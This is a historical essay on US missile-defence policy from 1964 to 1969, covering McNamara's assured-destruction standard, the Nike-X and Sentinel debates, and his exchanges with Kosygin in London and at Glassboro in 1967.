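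Damage limitation, the second aim, became harder to achieve as the Soviet Union built more missiles and put them in silos. McNamara recalled studies in which 70 percent of Americans survived and 60 million died, and he could not imagine a president starting a war that would kill so many. Damage limitation also set no limit on spending, because every new Soviet missile was another target. He remembered a commander of Strategic Air Command telling President Kennedy he planned for 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force chief cut the request to 3,000, and McNamara bought 1,000. Assured destruction gave him a standard for deciding how large a force was enough.

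He also seems to have accepted the argument about crisis stability, that leaders whose missiles could survive an attack would have less reason to fire them early. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviet Union was starting to protect its missile sites, McNamara replied "thank God", and a senator called for his resignation, perhaps as a joke.

To put a number on the standard, McNamara looked for a level of loss that no modern country could bear, described in the title of McNamara (1964) as *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*. His figures varied. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to Johnson dated 2 December, first gives 20 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of industry, then a fifth to a third of the population and a half to two-thirds of industry. In his San Francisco speech of September 1967, McNamara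 spoke of over a third of the population and half of industry.

In 1986, McNamara thought he had required US forces to be able to kill 100 to 125 million Soviet people, or 40 to 50 percent of the population, though he said he had forgotten the exact figures. He was certain that Soviet leaders would have found far smaller losses unacceptable. He had set the figure high so that they could not doubt the result, and had therefore bought a much larger force than deterrence required.

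### How Nike-X would have worked

The US Army began work on its first missile defence, Nike-Zeus, in the mid-1950s. Its radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once. Its interceptor was so slow that crews had to fire it before the target reached the atmosphere, and the army planned to use three for each incoming missile. Nike-X replaced this design in the early 1960s. By December 1964 McNamara was listing Nike-X production among the undecided questions in his budget, at a cost of $8 to $24 billion to defend 11 to 47 cities, according to a copy of his memorandum at the National Security Archive.

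Nike-X was meant to stop an attack in two stages. Long-range radars would detect the warheads far out in space and compute their paths. A large interceptor called Spartan (Olympia in the earlier papers) would then meet them up to 520 kilometres above the earth and up to 740 kilometres from its launcher. It would destroy them with X-rays from a nuclear explosion. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some protection.

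A smaller missile, Sprint, would intercept any warheads that got through. It could climb 24 kilometres in ten seconds, so its crews could wait until the air had separated the decoys from the warheads. New radars steered their beams electronically and could track many objects at once.

The attacker still had several advantages:

- **Decoys.** Spartan fired too high for the air to sort out the decoys, and McNamara expected the contest between decoys and radars to go on indefinitely.
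- **Saturation.** The defender had to place its Sprints in advance, while the attacker could choose its targets on the day. A plan with 1,100 Sprints for 25 cities allows about 44 for each. If every one hit its target, the forty-fifth warhead aimed at a city would still get through, and eight large Soviet missiles with six warheads apiece could deliver 48.
- **Fallout.** An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the radioactive dust into the cities.
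- **Blackout.** A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere leaves a region that radar cannot see through. The attacker could cause one deliberately, and the defender's own interceptors could cause one by accident. The Americans did not know how many explosions it would take to blind the long-range radars.

Testing had barely begun by November 1966. Of six Sprint flights, one had succeeded, two had partly succeeded and three had failed. Spartan was still being designed.

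### Three purposes, three refusals

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, wanted to start deployment at once. Their plan, which McNamara called Posture A, would cover the whole country thinly with Spartan interceptors and add Sprints around 25 cities. He compared it with a heavier Posture B for 50 cities. McNamara's later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put the investment at $9.9 billion for Posture A and $19.4 billion for Posture B, and he expected the final costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher.

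On 2 December he rejected all three possible purposes for such a system. He thought defending cities against the Soviet Union would fail because the Soviet Union would respond. Defending them against China could work, since he estimated that a $3.3 billion system would completely stop an attack by 25 Chinese missiles. But Johnson could wait, because China would need longer to build those missiles than the United States would need to build the defence. Defending American missile silos might become worthwhile in the late 1970s but was not yet necessary. Even if the threat was greater than he expected, the American missiles and bombers that survived an attack could kill 65 million people in the Soviet Union.

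### The arithmetic of action and reaction

McNamara made his main argument to Johnson and the Joint Chiefs in Austin, Texas, on 6 December 1966. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) includes casualty figures that are partly missing from the Office of the Historian's copy, *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). McNamara argued that if the United States built the $10 billion system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States only 15 million. He said no Soviet government could rely on 15 million deaths to deter an American attack, so it would rebuild its forces until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand both its defences and its missiles, and after two decades each side would have spent $30 to $40 billion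 and gained nothing.

The American deaths, in millions, are estimates from McNamara's memorandum for a war in 1976. Soviet deaths are 65 million if the Soviet Union strikes first and 70 million if the United States does, whatever the United States builds. The last column, which McNamara did not calculate, applies Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk and counts only American deaths as losses.

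| American defence | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first | American first strike looks better if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Posture A, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Posture B, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Posture A, after a response | 90 | 75 | 83% |
| Posture B, after a response | 75 | 70 | 93% |

In the table, the Soviet Union responds to Posture A by adding 200 mobile missiles, and to Posture B by adding 650. McNamara warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack would greatly change the results. The figures exclude deaths from firestorms and disease, and are based on Nike-X working well.

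The figures only partly support his conclusion that defences would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". Even after the Soviet response, Posture B leaves 25 million more Americans alive if the Soviet Union strikes first. McNamara also thought that the Soviet Union could respond more cheaply, by putting several warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. A Soviet first strike would then kill 60 million Americans despite Posture B, still 40 million fewer than with no defence. This cheaper response would also be more vulnerable to an American first strike, the case McNamara expected Soviet planners to prepare for, because it concentrated the warheads on a few hundred large missiles.

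His cost estimates also weaken the claim that neither side would gain. If Soviet leaders thought that killing 22 million Americans in retaliation was enough to deter an attack, they could offset four dollars of American defence with one dollar of mobile missiles. At 44 million deaths the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union had to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. If Soviet leaders insisted on 80 million, they would have had to outspend the United States with a smaller economy. If they settled for 22 million, they could respond cheaply, but the defence would have cut American deaths by well over half. The claim therefore holds only if Soviet leaders insisted on being able to kill nearly as many Americans as before, whatever it cost.

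McNamara thought the Soviet Union would react to an American missile defence. When Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviets did not react, McNamara agreed that it would, but called their not reacting "inconceivable". He assumed that the Soviet Union had "essentially the same requirement" for assured destruction as the United States. Soviet military writers of the time wrote much more about surviving a war than about killing a fixed share of Americans. Still, a government that wanted above all to prevent an American attack would have had reason to add missiles, whether or not it used McNamara's standard.

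The table also helps explain why McNamara said so little about crises. In these figures, only Posture B with no Soviet response makes an American first strike much more tempting, and even that result depends on numbers rounded to the nearest five million. Cleveland (1967), in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, told the NATO allies in March that defences on both sides "should not provide any temptation to strike first", because neither side could expect to escape terrible damage. He based the American case against defences on cost and East-West tension. In the 1986 interview, McNamara listed instability in a crisis fourth among his objections to missile defence, after technical failure, cost and the Soviet response.

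### The Joint Chiefs' case

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied in Austin that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction with confidence. He argued that any response would take money from other Soviet programmes. Fitting several warheads on a missile would make each warhead less powerful, and Soviet planners could not be sure how many would get past the interceptors. Wheeler called deterrence a state of mind, and thought an American defence would strengthen it whatever the Soviet Union did. He estimated that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara's own figures for Posture B after a Soviet response are close to the lower end of that range.

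Admiral David McDonald, the chief of the navy, pointed out that the Soviet Union was already building more offensive missiles as well as ABMs. This was a serious objection, because the United States had no missile defence for the Soviet Union to react to. McNamara answered only that the Soviet defensive effort was wasted. He had a stronger reply when General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, said that Soviet defences had at least forced the United States to spend heavily on getting through them. McNamara agreed and added that "we have over-reacted". McConnell later argued for a new missile, saying that $2.5 million spent on offence could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defence. McNamara replied that he had been making the same point about ABMs.

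American plans for the following years are good evidence for McNamara's argument that a defence can provoke a bigger offence, although in this case the country reacting was the United States. The memorandum projects that the number of American long-range missiles would fall slightly between 1967 and 1976, from 1,566 to 1,539, while their warheads would rise from 1,566 to 6,931. McNamara had proposed the new MIRV missiles partly as a hedge against a large Soviet ABM system.

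### The scientists and the "thin" system

In Austin, Johnson kept asking for a middle course. As a fallback, McNamara offered a small system to protect missile silos and to stop a Chinese attack, an accidental launch, or a threat involving one or a few missiles. Johnson also wanted to know what he could negotiate with Moscow. The next day he told McNamara by telephone that he favoured talks on limiting ABMs and long-range missiles, according to the LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 11114* (1966). McNamara's later draft recommended both the small system, at about $4 billion, and the talks.

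On 4 January 1967 Johnson put the question to past and present science advisers. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records their answers. All opposed the Joint Chiefs' plan. Killian, who had led the 1955 panel on surprise attack, said that going beyond a first step would be "extremely dangerous". Jerome Wiesner, who had worked on air and missile defence for much of his career, now believed that the offence would always win. He and Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, thought that defences on both sides could lead to more deaths, because each side would build more missiles than it needed to overcome the other's defences. York conceded that a defence would save lives if it were the last step in the arms race, but he did not expect it to be.

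George Kistiakowsky, who had advised Eisenhower, also opposed the thin system. He thought China could get around it, for instance with missiles fired from submarines, and he predicted irresistible pressure to expand it. McNamara had made much the same argument about expansion against Posture A, saying that cities without Sprints would demand them. Now he called the decision on a thin system "marginal", though he warned that the government would be virtually unable to stop once it started building. His estimate for defending 25 cities had risen to $13 billion, and he expected the actual cost to reach $40 billion within ten years.

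Early in 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that they did not object to exploring limits on missiles with Moscow, but they still wanted to deploy Nike-X. Johnson delayed the decision by offering talks and asking Congress for $375 million in case the talks failed. That September, McNamara announced a thin system directed against China.

### Brennan's moral objection

Donald Brennan, a mathematician and strategist at the Hudson Institute, a research group near New York, made the best-known moral argument for missile defence in "The Case for Missile Defense" (1969). He thought a government should care more about keeping its own people alive than about being able to kill the enemy's, and he objected to a policy that deliberately left Americans exposed. Two years later he added "mutual" to "assured destruction" and pointed out that the initials spelled MAD. Brennan wanted both countries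 to build defences and limit offensive missiles, so that neither could destroy the other. Talensky had made a similar argument from the Soviet side.

McNamara warned Johnson that his own position seemed "to place dollars before lives", and he told the Austin meeting how hard it was to defend a policy that appeared to deny people protection. He argued that the protection would not last, and in a later interview at the National Security Archive he said of mutual assured destruction, "It's not mad, it's logical." His argument about protection answers Brennan only if the other side is free to add missiles and determined to do so. Under an agreed limit on offensive missiles, defences might have saved a great many lives, but each government would have had to give up the ability to destroy the other and trust that the limit would hold.

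### Wohlstetter and the missing spiral

Wohlstetter attacked the idea of an arms-race spiral in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974). Supporters of the idea often said that American planners overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. He compared official American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviet Union later built, and found the forecasts had usually been too low. He also found that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s.

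McNamara's memorandum contains a small example of the underestimation Wohlstetter described. A year earlier, analysts had expected the Soviet Union to have 300 to 360 of its two newest types of long-range missile by mid-1968, and they now expected 450 to 540. But McNamara's planners overestimated Soviet defences. They projected 3,000 interceptors by 1971 and, in their worst case, 7,200 by 1974, but the Soviet Union never extended its missile defence beyond the Moscow region. So Wohlstetter's evidence counts against a general spiral, but it does not show that ABMs had no effect, because the Americans developed MIRVs partly to overcome Soviet defences that were mostly never built.

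McNamara admitted in 1966 that he could "only conjecture" how widely the Soviet Union would deploy its missile defence system, but he planned for a large deployment because new American missiles took five to seven years to build. In 1986 he said only that "we believed" Moscow intended to defend the whole country. In a later interview he conceded that Americans "may have exaggerated the threat", although he was speaking of the Cold War in general.

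McNamara's other decisions fit the doctrine of stability less well. The hedge against Soviet defences included a new warhead for the Minuteman II with a 90 percent chance of destroying a heavily protected target, up from 50 percent. By Schelling's test this was a "bad" weapon, because it made Soviet missiles in their silos less safe. McNamara always denied wanting a first-strike capability, but in Austin Wheeler warned that the new Soviet programmes could "reduce our first-strike capability", and the notes record no disagreement.

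## Kosygin's answer in London and at Glassboro, 1967

On 21 January 1967 Johnson wrote to Kosygin proposing talks to "curb the strategic arms race". He told Kosygin that he had chosen Llewellyn Thompson to return to Moscow as ambassador because he wanted better relations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the appointment. Two days earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff had commented on a draft American position for such talks. They called it a possible "freeze agreement", which would level off both offensive and defensive missiles. Kosygin complained for months that the Americans wanted to limit only defences, but American officials had meant to discuss both from the start, and told their NATO allies so in March (*NAC ABM Briefing*, 1967).

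### London, February

Kosygin took five weeks to reply to Johnson. In the meantime he visited London, where the prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown, raised the subject of ABMs. The surviving account, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), is an American official's notes on the British record. A British diplomat in Washington showed him the record on 27 February but would not leave it with him.

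Brown asked the Soviet Union to consider a mutual halt to ABM development before it went too far. Kosygin said that his government had taken no final decision, then objected to the question. He understood Johnson and McNamara to see no reason to build defences when offensive weapons were cheaper. He called this "obscurantism and misanthropy", and asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He did not dispute the difference in cost, and said any child knew that offensive weapons were easier to buy.

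Kosygin also said he "fully understood" that one side's defences stimulate the other to develop new offensive weapons, which was the central step in McNamara's argument. But he thought, much as Talensky had argued in 1964, that nuclear war would be impossible and mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their defences. McNamara did not believe that anyone could perfect them.

Kosygin also argued that if both countries gave up ABMs, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. McNamara predicted that building ABMs would lead to more offensive weapons, and both men could have been right. A government that cancels its own defences has more money for missiles, but its rival then needs fewer missiles to get through. A ban on ABMs alone might therefore do little to slow the arms race. This was a good reason to limit both kinds of weapon together, as the Americans wanted.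 Kosygin instead asked for a programme to abolish all nuclear weapons, and wondered aloud whether that might take a hundred years.

Kosygin then asked which was better for peace, a country that relied on offensive weapons or one that relied on defensive ones. He thought a country was plainly concerned with defence if it built ABMs but "did not develop its offensive weapons". The Soviet Union did not meet this test, because it was quickly adding intercontinental missiles. Near the end he sounded less certain. He said ABMs were very costly, so he did not want to develop them, but that the position was "very complex" and the Americans and British had ignored "a whole series" of circumstances. According to the notes, he did not say what these were.

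Kosygin was more guarded in public. At a press conference in London, he implied that the defences around Moscow did not add to international tension, as the American newspaper editorial *Kosygin Opens a Door* (1967) pointed out. But in his reply to Johnson on 27 February, he agreed to discuss "means of limiting the arms race in offensive and defensive nuclear missiles". Johnson announced this on 2 March, then heard nothing more for over three months.

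### Glassboro, 23 June

The two leaders met in June because of a war in the Middle East. Kosygin had flown to New York to support the Arab states at the United Nations, and Soviet officials signalled that he wanted to see Johnson. He would not go to Washington because the Arabs might conclude that his visit to the United Nations had been a pretext. On the evening of 22 June the two governments settled on Glassboro, a college town in New Jersey about halfway between the two cities. In 1983 government historians used American files to reconstruct the talks for the State Department's *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective*. They concluded that Johnson had mainly wanted agreement to begin talks on ABMs, while Kosygin was more interested in the Middle East and Vietnam.

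Johnson raised the subject on the first morning, when the two were alone with their interpreters. He reminded Kosygin of the promise he had made three months earlier and asked to announce that day that talks would take place. He said many Americans wanted him to spend $40 billion on an ABM system, and he hoped to explore every way of avoiding it first. He added that even talks that ended in disagreement would be a step in the right direction. Kosygin replied that ABMs were not "the root and the cause" of tension in the world. He blamed offensive weapons far more, saying governments had developed them "beyond reason".

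At lunch Johnson asked McNamara to explain his views. The liveliest account comes from the notes of one of Johnson's secretaries, in the White House's *President Lyndon B. Johnson Daily Diary* (1967). She could hear the conversation until 2.15, when an aide closed the dining-room door because he thought her note-taking might be making the Russians nervous. Ten minutes later she resumed her notes on the back stairs, where noise from the kitchen drowned out some of the talk.

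McNamara began with the arms race. "We react to you," he said. "And we react to you," Kosygin answered, and called this an agreed point. McNamara said that both countries were following "an insane road" and could begin to limit weapons without disarming. The secretary taking notes could not hear part of what followed, then heard McNamara explaining that he did not want to limit defences while offensive forces went on growing. He thought that the growth of offensive forces endangered both countries, and that each would offset the other's defences.

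Kosygin asked whether he had misunderstood, and McNamara said he had been "very wrong". Kosygin then asked whether McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara admitted that he had, and that it was true.

McNamara had used the difference in price to predict how an opponent would respond to defences, but Kosygin took it as advice on what to buy. According to the State Department historians, Kosygin accused him of taking a commercial approach to a moral problem. McNamara had said earlier that the issue was not one of finding cheaper weapons, but in the secretary's notes he never explains why the price mattered to him. At the end of lunch, Kosygin told McNamara that he would understand if he became a Marxist. McNamara replied that perhaps he would, if Kosygin became a capitalist.

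Kosygin's most important reply at lunch survives in a garbled form. Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary, probably compiled his summary early in 1968, after officials had discussed what Kosygin had agreed to at Glassboro. In that summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin asks what mankind could gain from banning ABMs if it were "perfectly all right to continue to develop defensive weapons". ABMs are defensive weapons, so Read or a typist almost certainly wrote "defensive" for "offensive". The historians' version supports this correction, because in it Kosygin attacks the idea of halting defensive weapons while offensive ones grow. Read's summary contains a similar error for 25 June, when Kosygin objects to discussing "weapons systems only". The full record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, has "defensive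 systems only".

With the correction made, it is clear that Kosygin refused to limit ABMs alone but would agree with McNamara if McNamara would consider "the entire complex of the arms race", offensive and defensive. McNamara answered that he had never suggested limiting defences alone. By the end of lunch, the two governments seemed to agree on what the talks should cover.

That afternoon Johnson told Kosygin again that the United States meant to limit both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he was still shocked by McNamara's remark about cost. He promised to consult Moscow about a meeting on ABMs and to give Johnson an answer.

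### Glassboro, 25 June

When they met again two days later, Johnson asked Kosygin twice over lunch when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin still had no date to offer. Kosygin said his government wanted to reduce military spending. He was about to present a three-year budget, and many agencies were asking him for money he could not give them. But he did not see how the United States could spend less on its forces while it was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam. Until that war ended, he thought, talk of smaller budgets could only be academic.

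Kosygin complained again that the Americans wanted to discuss "defensive systems only", and Johnson again denied it. Kosygin then offered to come back from Moscow with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but said in the same reply that he saw no true possibilities while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. In a long private meeting after lunch, Johnson asked once more for a time and a place, and Kosygin insisted on discussing Vietnam and the Middle East first. Johnson still left Glassboro expecting talks on ABMs within about a month.

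### What Dobrynin said in August

On 4 August an American in Moscow, almost certainly Ambassador Thompson, wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk about a conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The letter is now at the National Security Archive. Thompson had told Dobrynin he was surprised that Kosygin still thought the Americans wanted to limit only ABMs. He also assured Dobrynin that the United States was not trying to "freeze an advantage", and asked whether Moscow thought the Americans wanted to deny it a defence against Chinese missiles. Dobrynin thought there had probably been some misunderstanding.

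Dobrynin said that diplomats had difficulty arguing this question because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points they were unable to dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and understood Dobrynin to say that the government had debated the matter at length. Dobrynin added his personal view, which he asked Thompson not to quote, that Johnson had made a mistake at Glassboro by having McNamara speak to Kosygin in front of so many people instead of alone. He thought the audience had inhibited McNamara, whom he had found much more convincing in private. Thompson pointed out that McNamara had not finished his explanation when the lunch broke up.

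### Why Kosygin refused

Kosygin may have rejected the American theory, or he may have understood it but suspected that the Americans wanted to freeze their lead in missiles. Or the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, may not have authorised him to negotiate.

The London conversation is the best evidence that Kosygin rejected the theory. He said there that he was astounded by the thinking behind the British question, and that perfected defences would bring peace. At Glassboro he was still indignant about the price of weapons after McNamara had tried to correct him. A participant in a later conference of American and Soviet officials recalled that the two countries had differed at Glassboro over what nuclear weapons were for. The National Security Archive holds the conference transcript.

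But in both places Kosygin accepted that each side reacts to the other. Neither set of notes records anyone telling him that missile defences could tempt a government to strike first. The caption to a photograph of the lunch, also at the National Security Archive, describes McNamara explaining to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. In the secretary's notes, though, McNamara talks about the arms race, as Brown and Harold Wilson had in London. He may have raised the danger of a first strike during the ten minutes she missed. If he didn't, Kosygin heard only half of the American case, the part about the arms race. He agreed with much of it, but would not accept that a country should therefore leave its people undefended.

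The suspicion that Washington wanted to freeze its lead fits the balance of forces. A freeze at late-1966 levels would have preserved an American advantage of nearly three to one in intercontinental launchers. A ban on ABMs alone would have stopped the Soviet Union in the one field where, as Kosygin said in London, it was doing more than the Americans. Delay suited Moscow better than either, because the Soviet Union could keep building both missiles and defences. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, also stresses the huge American advantage in offensive weapons at the time.

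Kosygin did not mention the American lead in any of these conversations, although it may have been one of the "circumstances" he referred to in London. Thompson's denial shows that the Americans expected the suspicion, but Thompson raised it himself, and Dobrynin does not seem to have taken it up. Kosygin also kept asking to include offensive weapons, although a freeze on them would have hurt the Soviet Union. His demand makes more sense if he wanted reductions, or the right to catch up first.

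There is more direct evidence that Kosygin lacked authority. He told the British that his government had made no final decision, and he told Johnson that he had to consult Moscow. Before the summit, the CIA reported that he was losing ground to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, expected him to do little more than recite fixed positions, because several members of the Politburo probably opposed the meeting. The CIA and Kohler were guessing from Washington, but Dobrynin was much closer to the decision. He described opponents with technical arguments, which suggests that Kosygin could not have settled the matter over lunch, however well McNamara spoke.

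Kosygin cited Vietnam and the Middle East as reasons to delay arms talks. Doing so would have caused him little trouble in Moscow, but he may also have been sincere. The State Department's official history of the period attributes the delay to this link between the talks and the two conflicts. But according to a separate State Department *Editorial Note*, Kosygin agreed in June 1968 to announce talks on strategic missiles, although neither conflict had been settled.

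## The San Francisco speech and the Sentinel decision, 1967–1969

By early August 1967 Moscow had still not set a date for talks, and McNamara had drafted a speech announcing that the United States would build a missile defence after all. He delivered it to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September, and spent most of it explaining why such defences were futile.

### What McNamara told the editors

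In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) began by defining assured destruction and first-strike capability in their usual senses. He added that the enemy had to believe that the United States could and would retaliate, and that planners should assume the worst plausible case.

The Soviet Union did not have a first-strike capability, and McNamara promised that the United States would never let it get one. He counted 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missiles on 41 submarines and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 could do the damage that assured destruction required. He believed that Moscow was not seeking a first-strike capability, but called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended. The Soviet Union could retaliate too, and McNamara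 said that the two countries "can mutually destroy one another" (Gwertzman, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*, Washington *Star*, 1967).

McNamara then said that in the arms race, either side's actions, "or even realistically potential actions", would trigger reactions on the other, whatever either side intended. Michael Krepon quotes this passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) and calls the speech "deeply conflicted". He also quotes McNamara's advice to Kennedy in December 1962 to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it".

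McNamara then repeated in public what he had told Johnson in Austin about a heavy defence, that the two countries could each spend $4 billion, $40 billion or $400 billion on the contest and gain nothing. But he also announced that production of a light defence against Chinese missiles would start by the end of the year. He said it would be "insane and suicidal" for China to attack the United States, but China might miscalculate. He went on to warn, in a passage that Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006) quotes at length, that new nuclear weapons had a "mad momentum" and that there would be pressure to turn the light system into a heavy one against the Soviet Union.

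The announcement was partly consistent with what came before it. McNamara opposed defending cities against the Soviet Union because he expected the Soviets to overcome the defence, whereas China had no intercontinental missiles and would not be able to overcome one for years. But a light defence against China could also become the first stage of a heavy one. McNamara had just argued that governments react to what a rival could do next, and by that reasoning Soviet planners would react to Sentinel, as the system soon became known.

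### Why he announced a defence he distrusted

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president about the draft almost seven weeks before the speech, though some Washington reporters guessed that Johnson had overruled McNamara at the last minute. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967), Rostow wrote that McNamara wanted to wait until mid-September to settle a few technical points, and thought the first production orders could not sensibly go out before December.

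Rostow saw no urgency either. He pointed out that China had talked aggressively but acted cautiously over the islands off Taiwan, on the Indian border and in Vietnam. He expected American retaliatory power to deter China and wanted the press to understand that there was "no reason for panic".

But China's weapons were improving. The country had exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964, launched a nuclear-armed missile two years later, and tested a hydrogen bomb six days before Glassboro. A newspaper editorial, *The Wrong Race* (1967), complained that McNamara had offered no fresh evidence of a Chinese threat since January, when he had told senators that a decision on such a system "need not be made this year". It overlooked the hydrogen bomb but was right that political pressure had grown.

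Much of this pressure came from Congress, which in 1966 had voted money to prepare for ABM production for the first time since 1959. After the speech, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said he hoped it was "not too late". Time's *The Missing Card* listed Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan among the Republicans who wanted a heavy system. It also quoted Pierre Gallois, a retired French general, who called the light system a sop to American hawks before the 1968 election.

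Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis for McNamara, gave the frankest explanation in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *SENTINEL Deployment* (1969). Its contents show that he wrote it in May 1968, a year before the date on the copy. The Joint Chiefs had been asking for a new intercontinental missile, a new bomber, new air defences and Nike-X. Enthoven thought that neither these programmes nor Sentinel was necessary, and he called the Sentinel decision "marginal". But he considered Sentinel the most useful of them, and thought that buying it made the others easier to refuse.

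Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author, was a deputy assistant secretary of defence at the time. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972), he attributes the decision to bureaucratic and domestic politics. He quotes an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency official who recalled that the agency had no part in the senior discussions before the speech. Halperin admits to guessing at some colleagues' positions, but Enthoven's memorandum, written for a superior rather than the public, supports his view.

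Soviet silence removed the best argument for waiting. Gwertzman reported that the administration had decided "somewhat reluctantly" to build the system, after nearly a year of trying to interest Moscow in talks. Officials had thought that the Russians would be easier to interest before the Americans started building. If Kosygin had agreed at Glassboro to a date for talks, Johnson would have had a reason to hold out longer, though perhaps not through an election year.

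### What the Army planned to build

The Army designed Sentinel to cost $5 billion and to have its first site working within 54 months, so it had to use equipment already in development for Nike-X. *SENTINEL System*, an engineering history from Bell Laboratories, lists six long-range radars, sixteen shorter-range ones, 480 Spartan interceptors and 192 Sprints, with a few more Sprints for Hawaii. Five of the long-range radars would stand along the northern border and the sixth in Alaska, to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. Each Spartan battery could protect a large oval area, called its footprint, and together the footprints would cover the whole country.

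Pentagon officials told Gwertzman that China might have 10 to 50 crude missiles by the mid-1970s. These could kill 5 to 10 million Americans, but a missile defence might keep the deaths below a million. A few interceptors could also stop an accidental launch.

The plan also left room for another 208 Sprints to protect Minuteman silos from a Soviet attack. In San Francisco, McNamara called this a "concurrent benefit" of the defence against China. Within two weeks he wrote in *Life* magazine that the United States would build the silo defence. Then, after meeting NATO allies in Europe, he said that nobody had decided. Halperin's account, given in a footnote, suggests that McNamara had not settled the purpose of this billion-dollar part of American strategy.

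Enthoven soon doubted all of it. By May 1968 the expected investment had risen from $4.5 billion to $5.8 billion in less than a year, and China had not tested the intercontinental missile that the Americans had predicted for late 1967. Enthoven recommended delaying Sentinel by a year. China did not deploy an intercontinental missile that could reach the American mainland until the early 1980s.

### How it looked from Moscow and Beijing

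Soviet diplomats in Geneva made no adverse comment on the announcement, according to Time. Their silence may mean only that they had no instructions. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, had warned in 1966 that the Soviet leaders seemed to feel themselves "under the gun".

Sentinel, as designed, could not stop a full Soviet attack, but it posed a more serious threat to a Soviet retaliation weakened by an American first strike. On the 1966 figures, such a strike might have left the Soviet Union with about 85 intercontinental missiles. Sentinel would have had more than five Spartan interceptors for each, although only the batteries in range could have fired at any one missile. The danger to Soviet retaliation would shrink as the Soviet force grew, and the Army did not expect to finish Sentinel until October 1974.

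The Soviet planner would also have asked what Sentinel might become. The Joint Chiefs and Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, openly called it the start of a large defence against the Soviet Union, and Brookings notes that early construction would have looked the same for either system. American planners had been alarmed by much weaker evidence of Soviet defences. In 1967 their worst case for 1972 was 5,450 Soviet interceptors, and Enthoven admitted a year later that nobody had seen any sign of the system that accounted for most of them. By that standard, preparing for a heavy American defence was a fairly moderate response.

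The problem was worse for China, because Sentinel was meant to work against Chinese missiles. American missiles and bombers could already destroy the small Chinese force, and now interceptors would stop whatever survived. By McNamara's definition, that would give the United States a first-strike capability against China. He had told the same audience that it would be an "intolerable threat" for another country to have that capability against the United States. China still objects to American defences on similar grounds.

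McNamara could have replied that China was less predictable than the Soviet Union, or that a defence against it was affordable. Neither answer assumes that leaving populations exposed keeps the peace. He accepted mutual vulnerability with the Soviet Union because he saw no way to avoid it, and chose to build a defence against China because he thought vulnerability there could be avoided.

### Protests and a new name

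In June 1968 Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, tried to delay funding for Sentinel for a year and lost 34 to 52, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*, 1968). Opposition spread once the Army began to acquire land near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, because suburban residents did not want nuclear warheads nearby, even on missiles meant to protect them.

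The sites also raised a question about the system's purpose. In a January 1969 speech to Congress, *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, a congressman described questioning an Army colonel about the site planned for Libertyville, some 40 kilometres from Chicago. The colonel conceded that Spartans at an air base in Wisconsin would protect the city just as well from a primitive Chinese attack. The congressman asked why, in that case, the Army would build them "on the city's doorstep".

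In March 1969, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told the new president, Richard Nixon, in a secret paper, *Modified Sentinel System* (Kissinger, 1969), that radars more than about 80 kilometres from a city could not control the Sprints that a heavy defence would need. Sites close to cities kept the option of a heavy defence open, and Kissinger expected some of the Joint Chiefs to oppose moving the sites away.

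The Pentagon had stopped work in February while Nixon reviewed the programme. On 14 March he announced a revised system, soon renamed Safeguard. Its aims, in order of priority, were to protect American retaliatory forces from the Soviet Union, to defend against China, and to defend against accidental or irrational attacks. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *SENTINEL-SAFEGUARD* (1973) gives a cost of $2.1 billion for the first phase, at two Minuteman bases in North Dakota and Montana.

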